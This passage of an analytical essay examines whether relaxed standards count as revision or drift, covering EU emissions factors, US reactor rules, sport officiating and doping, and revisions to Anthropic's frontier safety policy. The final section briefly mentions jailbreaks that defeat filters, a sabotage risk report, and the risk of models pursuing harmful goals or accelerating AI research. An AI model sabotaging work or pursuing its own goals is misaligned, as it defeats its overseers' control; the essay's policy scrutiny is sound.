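The conformity factor also combined two allowances with different justifications. The allowance up to 1.5 was for measurement error. Portable instruments are less accurate than a laboratory's, so a car that emitted exactly 80 milligrams would fail some tests through error alone. But errors go in both directions, and an allowance of 50% in the carmaker's favour will also pass cars that really emit 100 milligrams or more. The Commission therefore placed the risk of measurement error on the public rather than on carmakers.

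The rest of the allowance, from 120 to 168 milligrams, gave carmakers time because complying was difficult, not because nitrogen oxides had been found to be less harmful. The original limit was achievable, since the 2014 tests found that some cars did far better than others, and the researchers concluded that the necessary technology already existed. The timing also suggests that the allowance was an escape from the standard, because the road test was about to fail cars that companies were already selling.

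The later changes count in the Commission's favour because they all tightened the limit. It cut the planned factor of 1.5 to 1.43, and then to 1.1 for new models from September 2023, which makes the limit 88 milligrams. The Commission had also given dates, which managers rarely do when they say they will restore a standard once things settle down, and it ended up stricter than it had promised.

Public anger may have helped. Kim and Lannon (1995) write in *Systems Archetypes as Structural Pattern Templates* that people tend to let a goal drift until a crisis draws attention to the problem. The Volkswagen scandal was such a crisis, and with less attention the temporary factor might have lasted.

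The 2.1 multiple was thus a concession to the industry, but it was not drift, because the Commission announced it as temporary and later withdrew it. Judging whether it was too generous would require an estimate of how many people fell ill because the full limit took effect several years late, and answering the five questions would not produce that estimate.

### Reactors that approach their limits

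Most American reactors keep their fuel in a thick steel vessel full of hot water under high pressure. Neutrons from the fuel slowly make the steel brittle. If an accident suddenly chilled the vessel, the stress could crack it at an existing flaw, an event called pressurised thermal shock. In 1985 the NRC set a limit on embrittlement, expressed as a temperature, beyond which a plant could not keep running without further analysis.

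In June 2011 the AP reported, in a story CBS News ran as *U.S. nuke regulators weaken safety rules*, that regulators had relaxed the limit for reactor vessels twice as reactors aged. They raised it first to 50% above the original limit and then, in 2010, to 78% above. The AP found the same sequence for other parts: a component no longer met the rules, studies by industry and government found the rules "unnecessarily conservative", the NRC loosened them, and the plant was back in compliance. Several engineers independently called this "sharpening the pencil".

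Percentages of a Fahrenheit temperature are a poor guide to danger because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The NRC's reasons are more informative. Its *Alternate Fracture Toughness Requirements for Protection Against Pressurized Thermal Shock Events* (2010) relies on research that found the risk of a crack through the vessel wall to be much lower than earlier estimates. Under the new rule, plants that fail certain checks on flaws have to show that this risk is below one in a million a year. Even if all 104 US reactors of the time had been at that level, such a crack would have been expected about once in 10,000 years. The research's risk estimates come from models, but they are evidence about harm, which the second water company did not have.

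The NRC also attached conditions to the new limits. An operator that wants to use them must examine its vessel with ultrasound and compare the flaws with those the research assumed, counting any at least 0.075 inches (1.9 mm) deep. It must also check whether steel samples are becoming brittle faster than the NRC's formula predicts. Industry commenters asked the NRC to drop this check, arguing that the formula already allowed for variation. The NRC refused and made the check more thorough because it had few samples of steel exposed to heavy doses of radiation.

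The timing and the industry's self-interest suggest drift. The NRC expected no vessel to exceed the old limits within its original 40-year licence, but several were getting close, and others would probably exceed them during a 20-year extension. All 59 comments on the drafts came from the industry. Entergy, which owned the Palisades plant in Michigan, later applied to use the new limits, according to an NRC document on the case.

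In its reply to the AP, the NRC (2011) said that it makes important safety decisions "without regard for potential economic impacts on plant operators". It added that experts regularly review standards as new information arrives, and that the result can be a stricter rule. Yet the summary of the 2010 rule lists as a benefit that it "reduces regulatory burden" for owners who expect to exceed the old limits. This is compatible with the NRC's claim to disregard economic impacts only if the agency first concluded that the new limits were safe and then considered the burden.

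The NRC did not extend the new limits to future reactors. It had modelled three existing plants in detail and could not be sure that vessels of newer designs would behave the same way. That is a reasonable technical argument, and industry commenters had suggested the restriction. Still, new reactors remain under the older, stricter limits, while steel that has spent decades beside a reactor core may qualify for the looser ones.

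The questions don't settle whether the NRC's new limits for reactor vessels were revision or drift. The NRC had real evidence and imposed real checks, but it acted when owners needed relief, and nobody outside the industry commented. An outsider would have to go through the fracture calculations to find out whether the new limits were right.

### Tubes, valves and a postponed inspection

The rule on steam generators is easier to judge. Steam generators carry heat out of the reactor's radioactive water through thousands of thin metal tubes. The old standard allowed cracks no deeper than 40% of the tube wall. By the 1990s tubes were cracking widely, and Donn reports that the Catawba plant in North Carolina had found more than 8,000 corroded tubes, over half of its total.

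In 1995 NRC staff let plants keep running if they passed an alternative test using electrical currents. The NRC's safety advisers wrote in a 2001 report that staff had accepted some possibility of missing tube cracks "of objectionable depth" and leaving them in place until the next shutdown. Otherwise, plants would have had to repair many tubes or take them out of service.

The staff had a case, because crack depth was difficult to measure and a limit is weak if inspectors cannot check it. The NRC also maintained that a plant would contain any radiation from ruptured tubes. But on the published account, the change looks like drift. Nobody had found that deep cracks were harmless, and the staff accepted a test that might miss them at a time when enforcing the depth limit could have closed many plants. Joe Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer who objected at the time, later called the agency's conclusion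 "wishful thinking".

According to the AP, the general standard for the valves that hold in radioactive steam allowed each valve to leak 11.5 cubic feet an hour, or 46 for a set of four. In 1999 the NRC let plants apply for a combined limit of up to 200, a little over four times as much. The AP's figure of "up to 20 times the original limit" is closer to the 17 times one gets by comparing the new limit for four valves with the old limit for one. In 2007 a reactor in Georgia reported a combined leak of 574 cubic feet an hour, so the higher limit had not ended the violations. The AP's account does not cover how much leaked steam would matter in an accident, which one would need to know to judge the higher limit.

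In 2001 the NRC learned that corrosion was cracking nozzles on reactor vessels, and it let operators put off inspections until their next scheduled shutdown. In February 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the top of the vessel, leaving only a fraction of an inch of lining. By the NRC's own analysis, the lining could have burst within two months. The NRC replies that the owner had lied to it and was fined $5.5 million, and that the plant stayed shut until it was repaired. The lies help to explain why the NRC did not know how bad the corrosion was. But the NRC allowed the delay to suit shutdown schedules, just after new evidence had shown that the danger was greater.

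Irene Wielawski's review of the dispute, *A Frustrating AP Series on Nuclear Safety* (CJR, 2011), faulted both sides. She thought the AP had a solid story about a regulator that accepted lower standards to keep reactors running, but weakened it with alarming quotations that led nowhere. The industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute (2011), accused the AP of ignoring recent evidence of improved performance. When a reporter asked for the industry's own studies of breakdowns, the institute's chief safety officer said they were private because operators would be less candid if the public could read them. He may have been right about candour, but keeping the studies private prevents outsiders from checking the most important evidence about harm.

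### When every correction is sound

The nuclear dispute raises a problem that examining one change at a time will miss. Suppose a regulator has ten limits, five of them 20% too strict and five 20% too lax. Companies run into the strict limits and pay for research on them, and the regulator raises each one to the right level. Nobody studies the lax limits, because they cause companies no trouble. The limits were right on average before, and now they are 10% too lax. Yet every change rested on good evidence, and anyone starting afresh would have chosen the same five new levels.

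The ANS, the professional society of American nuclear engineers, gives an innocent reason why the rules have been relaxed. It describes the early rules as extremely conservative and the later ones as based on growing operating experience. That could well be true of the rules that the NRC has revised, but some others were probably too lax from the start, since they were written without any operating experience to go on.

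US law also makes it easier to loosen a rule than to tighten one. Under the "backfit rule", the NRC generally cannot impose an improvement on an existing plant unless the improvement brings "a substantial increase" in public protection, but the NRC can relax a limit if safety remains adequate. The backfit rule sensibly spares owners from rebuilding plants for trivial gains, but over decades the unequal tests would favour looser limits even if the NRC's staff had no bias.

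Not every change has relaxed the rules. A 1995 amendment made the NRC's method of calculating embrittlement binding, including its safety margin (Federal Register, 1995). But the pressure for relaxation has continued. A petition that the NRC described in a 2025 notice again calls the method overly conservative and out of date, and the 2010 alternative was still in force in July 2026 (eCFR, *Alternate fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events*).

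A regulator could correct for this by reviewing its limits on a timetable, including those nobody complains about, and publishing the results whether they support loosening or tightening. It could also work out how many limits it has loosened and tightened since the 1980s, and by how much. For the NRC, those figures would be a better test for drift than the AP's examples or the agency's assurances.

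## Whether a lowered standard can be raised again: cases from sport

Disputes like the one over reactor limits drag on because outsiders cannot easily compare a rule with how officials apply it and with the results. In sport, leagues publish their rules, officials apply them on camera, and the results are recorded, so people can check whether a standard that slipped was ever restored.

In three sports, officials enforced something other than the written rule, and each sport responded differently. Baseball's umpires moved back towards the rulebook. Professional cycling at first tolerated moderate doping, then made doping harder a decade later. The National Basketball Association (NBA) rewrote its rule to match what referees already allowed.

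### Baseball's strike zone

In baseball, an umpire judges every pitch that the batter lets pass. If the pitch goes through the strike zone, an imaginary box above home plate, it is a strike, and three strikes put the batter out. Otherwise it is a ball, and four balls let him walk to first base. The standard that can slip is how closely umpires follow the zone in the rulebook. The size of the zone is not a higher or lower standard, because a bigger zone helps pitchers and a smaller one helps batters.

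Major League Baseball (MLB) has redrawn the strike zone several times, according to MLB's *Strike Zone*. In 1963 the zone was set to run from the knees to the top of the shoulders. Pitchers dominated the 1968 season, so the league lowered the top of the zone to the armpits and reduced the height of the pitcher's mound. In 1988 it lowered the top again, to halfway between the shoulders and the top of the trousers. In 1996 it moved the bottom from the top of the knees to just below the kneecap.

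MLB may have made the last two changes, in 1988 and 1996, to match umpires who had stopped calling high strikes and begun calling low ones. But it gives a reason only for the 1969 change, and there is no good record of the zone umpires were calling in 1988 or 1996, because MLB did not use cameras to check their calls until the early 2000s.

The first camera system, QuesTec, was unpopular, and Curt Schilling, a leading pitcher, attacked one of its cameras with a bat (MLB Trade Rumors, *Atlantic League To Shelve Robot Umpires, Return Mound To Standard Distance*, 2022). In 2009 Zone Evaluation replaced QuesTec in every ballpark, according to Steve the Ump's *Bat / Ball / Plate*. Zone Evaluation recorded each pitch's position more than 20 times on its way to the plate, and after each game the plate umpire received a disc that assessed his accuracy.

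*The Commissioner Speaks*, an article in The Hardball Times, reports that Brian Mills, a sports management researcher at the University of Florida, found that umpires became substantially more accurate from 2007 onwards. It also quotes the league's commissioner as saying that the aim was to make the strike zone consistent from one umpire to the next, without changing it.

*Statistical analysis of batter productivity from changed strike zone could spell trouble* (2017) reports that umpires' greater accuracy came "at the expense of total offense", meaning that batters produced less. Mills (2017), in *Policy Changes in Major League Baseball*, notes that people often attribute the decline in batting since 2006 to stricter drug testing. Both may have contributed, so it is hard to say how many runs were lost to better umpiring.

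### A lenient grade and a machine's verdict

For two decades, Major League Baseball gave umpires a two-inch buffer on every side of the strike zone when grading their calls, according to CBS Sports' *MLB changed its evaluation of umpires* (2025), which cites a report in The Athletic. An umpire could therefore call strikes in a zone up to four inches wider than the rulebook's without losing marks. The cameras were more precise than this, with a claimed accuracy of within an inch, according to Boston University. In practice, the league held umpires to the rulebook zone plus a buffer it had set itself.

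The league needed the umpires' union to agree to any change in the buffer, and the two reached an agreement in December 2024. In the first month of the 2025 season, umpires called fewer strikes on the edges of the zone, and their calls were more accurate than at the start of any season since 2015. The new way of grading seems to have changed their behaviour within weeks, after twenty years with the same buffer.

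Another explanation is that umpires knew a machine would soon be checking them in public. Since the start of the 2026 season, pitchers, catchers and batters have been able to challenge a call. Hawk-Eye cameras then decide it, and the scoreboard shows the result within seconds, according to Quartz's *Robot umps make the big-league roster in 2026*. Each team gets a limited number of challenges, according to AARP's *Are You Ready for Robots to Call Balls and Strikes?*, so umpires still make nearly all the calls.

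FanSided, a network of fan sites, says umpires' rate of calling strikes on edge pitches has fallen by more than a third since 2022. It attributes the fall to deterrence from the upcoming challenge system, because the 2025 drop came before that system took effect. But the new grading also began in 2025, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

Early figures suggest a further change in 2026. LRS (2026), a company blog, reports that in 2025 umpires called strikes on 54.3% of fastballs that crossed the plate up to four inches above the machine's upper line. Early in the 2026 season they called strikes on 40.8%. The blog also reports a sharp rise in walks, which had stayed between 8.2% and 8.7% of batters' turns from 2021 to 2025. These figures come from a vendor, and those for 2026 cover only part of the season. Pitchers and umpires may both have adjusted since.

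The machine uses a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height, instead of the rulebook's zone. The rulebook defines the zone by the batter's shoulders, trousers and kneecaps as he prepares to swing, which Boyle, in *The universal strike zone*, argues is too subjective to measure against. Umpires had typically called strikes from 24.2% to 55.6% of the batter's height, according to LRS. For a batter six feet tall, the umpires' zone was about 22.6 inches high and the machine's is about 19.1.

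MLB could enforce the strike zone exactly only after replacing the written standard with one that a camera could apply. The replacement is clearer and treats batters of the same height more fairly, but it is a new standard, so no one can claim that the old zone has been restored.

The wait was long partly because some fans thought that umpires' quirks, and the arguments they caused, were part of the game. The Atlantic League, an independent professional league, had tried automated calls and decided in 2022 to drop them. The major leagues may have accepted a system of a few challenges per game because it keeps the umpire and still exposes his worst mistakes.

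### Cycling's blood limit

Erythropoietin (EPO) is a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles. Extra EPO therefore helps a cyclist ride faster for longer. It spread through professional cycling from the late 1980s, and by the mid-1990s riders used it widely and laboratories still had no test for it.

The fullest account is *Report to the President of the Union Cycliste Internationale* (Marty, Nicholson and Haas, 2015), by an independent commission that the UCI, cycling's world governing body, appointed to investigate its own past. The commission drew on interviews with 174 people and the UCI's files. It reported that team doctors and managers begged the UCI in 1996 to start blood checks because they feared that riders would die.

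The UCI responded in 1997 with a limit on haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume that red cells occupy. Men above 50% and women above 47% could not race for 15 days. The commission heard that the UCI had wanted 53% for men and that riders had asked for 50%. This fits the view that competitors may want a common rule to protect them from one another, although the riders may simply have feared for their health.

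Some riders' blood had previously reached 58% or 60% red cells, and Marty and colleagues think the limit probably prevented deaths. But an anti-doping expert they interviewed said that more than 90% of riders had a natural level of about 42% or 43%. Such a rider could raise his level by about a sixth and still be allowed to start.

Riders quickly learned to dope within the limit. They checked their own blood in centrifuges, adjusted their doses and diluted their blood with saline, which took less than half an hour. Testers noticed fresh needle marks in riders' armpits. The commission described the rule's message as "you could dope, but not too much". One former rider said his colleagues thought the rule had legalised EPO up to a limit, and that anyone who had not used it before 1997 certainly started afterwards. He could not have known this about every rider, but others also told the commission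 that the rule had spread the drug.

Doping was still against the rules, and the UCI had never presented the limit as permission to dope. But the limit was the only part of the standard the UCI could check, so it became the standard in practice, and riders tried to get as close to it as they could without going over.

Average haematocrit in the UCI's unpublished data fell steadily after 1997, an apparent success, but began to rise again in 2003 and 2004. German Sport University Cologne's *UCI Blood Study (2005)* reports that, around the same time, far more riders had very few reticulocytes, or newly made red cells. The study took this as a clear sign that riders were adding blood, because the body makes fewer new red cells after a transfusion. Riders had turned to transfusions because a urine test for EPO had come into use in 2001.

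Lowering the limit would not have solved the problem, because natural levels vary widely. *Athlete biological passport* (2024), a scientific review, cites a finding that 10.4% of elite male rowers are above 51% without doping. A limit of 45% would have banned many honest athletes, while the 50% limit let athletes with low natural levels dope without exceeding it. Malcovati, Pascutto and Cazzola concluded in *Hematologic passport for athletes competing in endurance sports* that upper limits had "essentially failed to deter" blood doping.

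### Why the UCI did not press harder

The UCI could have tried other methods. Riders are most likely to be caught while preparing for a race, so tests out of competition matter most. From 2002 to 2005, only 2.5% of the UCI's 21,345 tests were done out of competition, or about 130 a year. The official in charge thought these tests were a waste of money.

He also helped riders avoid detection. In January 2002 he told teams in writing that the EPO test could sometimes detect the drug a week after use, not only three or four days as announced. When a rider's results looked suspicious, the UCI often warned him instead of testing him again by surprise. Marty and colleagues describe this as a policy of containment, which protected riders' health and the sport's image but did little to catch riders who doped.

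They did not find that the UCI's leaders had knowingly let particular champions cheat, and the UCI was among the first federations to adopt new laboratory tests. But the UCI was supposed both to promote cycling and to expose doping, which embarrassed the sport more than anything else, and until 2006 it usually put promotion first.

Containing the doping problem then became harder. In May 2006 Spanish police found more than 200 bags of blood in a raid on a doctor who treated riders. Floyd Landis, who won that summer's Tour de France, failed a drug test. In July 2007 two German television networks stopped their live broadcasts of the Tour, and a German sponsor announced that it was leaving. Meanwhile the UCI had hired Anne Gripper, who had good contacts among national anti-doping agencies, to run its anti-doping programme. The UCI raised the programme's budget, and out-of-competition tests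 rose from 1,457 in 2007 to 5,007 in 2008.

### A limit for each rider

In 2008 the UCI introduced the athlete biological passport, which compares a rider's blood samples with his own earlier ones. Three experts examine his record separately. If all three think it indicates doping, the rider may offer another explanation, such as illness or training at altitude. The experts then review the record again, and if all three still think it indicates doping, the UCI opens a disciplinary case.

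Testers also use the passport to decide whom to test. In the passport's first months, the UCI took 1,500 samples from 854 riders, and 23 riders needed further examination, according to Cycling Weekly's *Biological passport shows 23 riders with possibly suspect values*. Three riders were convicted of blood doping in 2007, whereas 26 tested positive for EPO or similar drugs in the passport's first three years. In 20 of those cases, an unusual blood record had led to the test.

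The figures for positive tests cannot show that doping fell, because more positives can mean either more doping or better detection. Better evidence comes from what riders had to do to avoid being caught. One rider's doctor told him to transfuse at most 150 to 200 ml of blood at a time, whereas earlier teams had used 500 ml bags. The reported performance gains from doping shrank from 10–15% to about 3–5%. Several groups told the commission that a clean rider could now compete, whereas earlier a rider who wanted to win big races had no real choice but to dope.

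How many riders still doped is much less clear. One respected figure in the sport told the commission that 90% did, and another put it at about 20%. Some of that difference may come from different ideas of what counts as doping. Some riders' blood records were also suspiciously steady, as if the riders were adjusting their doses to keep them that way. Riders declined more than 95% of requests to use their samples anonymously for research into new tests.

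Cyclingnews' *CIRC recommends retroactive testing, survey of doping* compares the biological passport with the 50% haematocrit limit, since riders can see their own blood data and dope just enough to avoid suspicion. The comparison is fair, but the passport leaves them much less room. A rider with a natural haematocrit of 43% could raise it by seven points under the old limit, but under the passport he can raise it only by about as much as could pass for normal variation.

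In *World cycling is broken*, Dimeo (2015) took the commission's findings as evidence that the passport had not deterred dopers, and argued for lifting the ban on doping. Lifting it would remove the mismatch between rule and practice but bring back the pressure on riders who do not want to take drugs. The evidence better supports the view that the passport probably reduced how much riders doped, and perhaps how many did, without ending doping.

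The improvement required money, effort and time. In 2012, out-of-competition tests took up 53% of the anti-doping foundation's budget. Riders had to tell testers where they would be every day, and cases could take years. Denis Menchov's two-year ban, imposed partly for abnormal results from the 2009 Tour, became public only in 2014. Scientists had also needed a long time to develop the method, and Saugy and Leuenberger trace its milestones back to 1996.

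### Basketball's travelling rule

A basketball player must bounce the ball to move with it. Once he picks it up, he may take only a limited number of steps before he stops, passes or shoots. Taking too many is called travelling, and his team loses the ball.

In 2009 the NBA changed its rulebook to let a player take two steps. The rulebook had previously allowed one, according to ESPN's *NBA to alter traveling rules*. That March Joe Borgia, who oversaw the league's referees, had said they had long been told to ignore the rulebook on this point. He could not remember a time when they had enforced the one-step limit. Old film shows stars as far back as Bob Cousy, who played in the 1950s, taking two steps without being penalised.

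The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that NBA executive Stu Jackson denied anything had changed except some "antiquated language". The old text let players use "a two-count rhythm" to stop, according to *Despite rewriting rule, NBA says traveling same*. That phrase does not obviously mean one step, so Jackson's denial is more plausible than ESPN's account makes it sound. But if the old text had clearly allowed two steps, referees would not have needed instructions to ignore it.

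The argument for calling this honest codification is that players, referees and spectators now had one rule to read. wanja (2009), posting on an officials' forum, relayed the point that nobody had known what a two-count rhythm was, and that the standard was now at least known. A written rule also makes favouritism easier to challenge in a league where people suspected that stars were allowed an extra step.

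Others saw decline. The Hook's *Doin' the two-step* joked that Borgia had changed the rule so that players would no longer be breaking it. Walt Frazier, a former star turned commentator, thought the league had relaxed the rule years earlier to raise scoring. The league would have had a motive, since high scores are entertaining, but the film of Cousy suggests that the leniency was older than the scoring problems Frazier had in mind.

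Rewriting the rule did not lower the standard in use, because referees went on calling the game as before. If the standard fell, it did so decades earlier, without an announcement that anyone could oppose. Allowing a second step also does little harm. It puts defenders at a disadvantage, but both teams can take it and nobody is hurt. The case for writing the practice into the rule would be weaker if the rule protected somebody outside the game.

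The rule had to set when to start counting steps as well as how many to allow. Referees started from the "gather", the moment when a player takes control of the ball after bouncing it. A step before the gather does not count, so a referee who judges the gather to happen later lets the player cover more ground under the same two-step limit. RealGM's *NBA Will Add Section Within Traveling Rule To Define Gather* reports that officials had used the word for years before the rulebook defined it in 2019.

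The 2019 text defines the first step as the first time a foot touches the floor after the gather, as theScore's *League clarifies rules on traveling, changes to lineup announcements* reports. The league also told referees to pay special attention to travelling and promised to explain the rule to players and fans. An agreed definition makes stricter enforcement possible, because a referee who penalises a star can point to the text. Counting the travels that referees missed before and after 2019 would show whether they became stricter.

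### What made the standards rise

| Case | What raised or fixed the standard | How long it took | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball umpires | Cameras, stricter grading, then players' challenges | About 25 years from the first cameras to the challenge system | Less batting at first, more walks later, and a bargain with the umpires' union |
| Cycling's 50% limit | A blood check with a 15-day stop | It restrained the worst abuse quickly | It encouraged doping below the limit |
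| Cycling's passport | Each rider's own record, with more surprise tests | 11 years after the limit | Money, privacy and slow cases |
| NBA travelling | A written rule that matched practice | Decades of tolerance, then 10 years between the rewrites | Giving up the stricter reading |

The two cases in which conduct improved are partly consistent with the view that standards fall easily and hardly rise at all. EPO became normal in cycling in less than a decade, and the UCI took another decade to act against it effectively. Neither umpires nor riders seem to have raised their own standards simply because a good season showed them that they could. Someone had to intervene, and keep intervening, because riders found a new way to dope after almost every new test.

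But the cases are also evidence that asymmetric adjustment is not a fixed trait. The lending staff in Oliva and Sterman's study had no outside measure of how much time a customer deserved, so they relied mainly on their own habits. Umpires were compared with an outside standard after every game they worked behind the plate, and they improved while doing the same job under the same pressure. How far standards can rise may therefore depend on the feedback people get about their work. No experiment has separated the effect of this feedback from that of the threat of a bad grade.

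Measurement did little when nobody acted strictly on the results. Baseball's cameras could detect errors that the league's grading ignored, and the UCI used suspicious blood results to warn riders it should have been investigating. In both sports, behaviour changed quickly once the people being measured could not negotiate their way out of the consequences.

A shared rule mattered most in cycling, where a clean rider had been at a disadvantage of 10% or more against his rivals. Few riders could accept that, just as few hockey players would wear a helmet if no one else did. The passport could change this without catching every cheat, as long as it shrank the advantage of cheating enough for a clean rider to expect a career.

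### What sport has that most fields lack

Each of these sports has one body that writes the rules for all competitors at the top level. A factory that dislikes a state's pollution rules can often move, but a team that dislikes baseball's new zone cannot move to a league with an easier one and keep the same opponents, audience and pay.

Sport also repeats the same judgement many times. The Boston University researchers collected nearly four million called pitches from 11 seasons, or about 360,000 a season, so even a small change in umpires' behaviour can be detected quickly. A regulator may make only a few dozen decisions a year about cracked pipes, no two of them alike, so a change in its strictness is harder to detect.

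Results also come quickly in sport. A challenged pitch call is settled in seconds, while a bank may not learn for years that it lent too freely, and a reactor may run safely for decades under an incorrect limit.

Cycling had a single rule-maker and frequent tests, but nobody could tell at the end of a race who had doped, so informed people's estimates of the share of riders doping ran from 20% to 90%. This makes cycling a better guide than baseball to fields where failures stay hidden. It also shows that having a single rule-maker guarantees little, because the UCI had authority over every professional rider throughout the 1990s and used it to keep doping within medical limits. Police raids frightened riders more in those years than the UCI's tests did, and they came from governments, whose income did not depend on cycling's reputation.

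## Whether AI companies' safety standards have fallen

AI companies have even more control over their safety standards than the UCI had over cycling's. Each company writes its own safety rules, tests its own models against them and can amend the rules when the results are inconvenient. Since 2023 the leading companies have published these rules as frontier safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards required for models with particular abilities. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day.

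Frameworks are built around capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a chemical or biological weapon. For such models, Anthropic has to run filters that block dangerous questions and answers. It must also protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could use them to run the model without the filters.

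Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. A change to Anthropic's framework therefore tends to matter beyond the company.

A company's stated standard is its published framework, and its standard in use is what it does when a model is ready to sell and a rival is about to release its own. Anthropic's two standards appear to have moved in different directions in 2026. The company weakened its promises but began to hold models back without having promised to.

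### Anthropic's rules from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, ASL-3 was stricter and meant for more dangerous models, and the levels above were mostly undefined. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment.

In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the policy. The shortfalls that Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy updates page were small. The company had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one field, the testers had not designed their evaluations to give the required warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale short of a threshold.

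Version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect the same day, relaxed two of the rules that Anthropic had not met. The company doubled the interval between evaluations to six months and accepted informal estimates in place of the sixfold buffer.

This is close to the trap that Meadows described. Being three days late would not by itself justify extending the interval by three months. Anthropic argued that the short interval had made its teams choose frequent testing over thorough testing. That is plausible, but the longer interval also lets a model improve through further training for twice as long before anyone has to test it again. The merit of the change depends on how much better the later evaluations were, and Anthropic's review contained only the company's own judgement that the extra days had helped.

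Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance. It now had to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold, using whatever tests seemed best at the time. Its reason was that fixed tests go out of date and can miss or exaggerate a danger. But outsiders no longer had a fixed standard that they could check for themselves. SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, responded by lowering Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5.

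Version 2.0 also strengthened some standards and weakened others. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research, and it began to write reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards. But a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help no longer triggered stronger safeguards, only more testing. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, but dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below.

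Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, in the same month that it first put ASL-3 into effect. The standard had already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and it now excluded theft by any sophisticated insider or any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons came from many people getting unguarded access to a model, and that they were more likely to get it through a jailbreak, a trick that defeats the filters, than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model.

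That argument is about harm, which counts in its favour, but it is not conclusive, because a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone access without safeguards. The timing also invites suspicion, because Anthropic decided that it did not need to defend against these insiders just before it would have been required to.

### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Version 2.2, which had taken effect nine months earlier, still included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 no longer contains this language.

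Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several of the old requirements are now only in the second group. The most demanding is security good enough to stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic will argue for these measures, but it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The new version also drops nuclear and radiological weapons from the list of risks without explanation.

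Anthropic did not remove any existing safeguards. It promised to maintain ASL-3 protections or better, and it added three things. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public, nonbinding goals on which the company grades itself. Every three to six months, a Risk Report assesses the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally, and explains why the company went ahead with them. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model above the research threshold and Anthropic has withheld information that readers would need to judge the report.

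| Part of the policy | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Required if safeguards are not adequate | Left to Anthropic's judgement, except in some cases that depend on rivals |
| Existing protections against weapons misuse | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher thresholds, though loosely defined | Recommended for the whole industry |
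| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower set at an entry-level researcher's work | One higher threshold |
| Publication | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Regular Risk Reports and a roadmap |
| Outside review | Expert input on assessments | Full public review in some cases, or any review that the company's trust requests |

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in its governance, the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers. The July version requires Anthropic to share the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees, a weaker commitment than its earlier promise to share it with all staff who had regular clearance.

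The roadmap contains a rule against drift. Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. It has reached several goals so far. By April it had launched its planned research projects on security, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October it completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. A company that sets its own goals can choose ones it expects to meet, though Anthropic had described its confidence in meeting this one as moderate.

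The Risk Reports are more candid than most corporate documents. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks down the risk that the company's models have harmful goals into eight claims and lists the ways its reasoning could fail. Anthropic considers a severe, hidden and pervasive flaw of this kind very unlikely, but thinks that if one existed, its defences would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

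### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic has repeatedly redefined its threshold for AI systems that do AI research. If models can improve their successors, AI abilities might advance faster than anyone can test them. In March 2025 the company split this threshold into two levels. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would then have to identify in writing the main risks from a model that pursued its own goals and explain how it had reduced those risks.

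On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower level. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower level.

The remaining threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In April, Anthropic specified that this meant doubling the pace of progress, not the productivity of its researchers. An example in version 3.4 shows how demanding this is. If, in a normal year, the computing power used to train models triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, the total gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace would require an 81-fold gain in one year. If computing power still only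 tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years.

In July Anthropic also specified that the threshold depends on the overall pace of progress, including gains from computing power. If computing power stopped growing but AI tools helped researchers make algorithms nine times as efficient in a year, algorithms would be improving twice as fast as before. The overall gain would still be ninefold, though, so the threshold would not be met. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady overall pace is a weaker reason to expect it. This reasoning is coherent, but the change also excluded a case in which people would already be relying heavily on AI to build AI.

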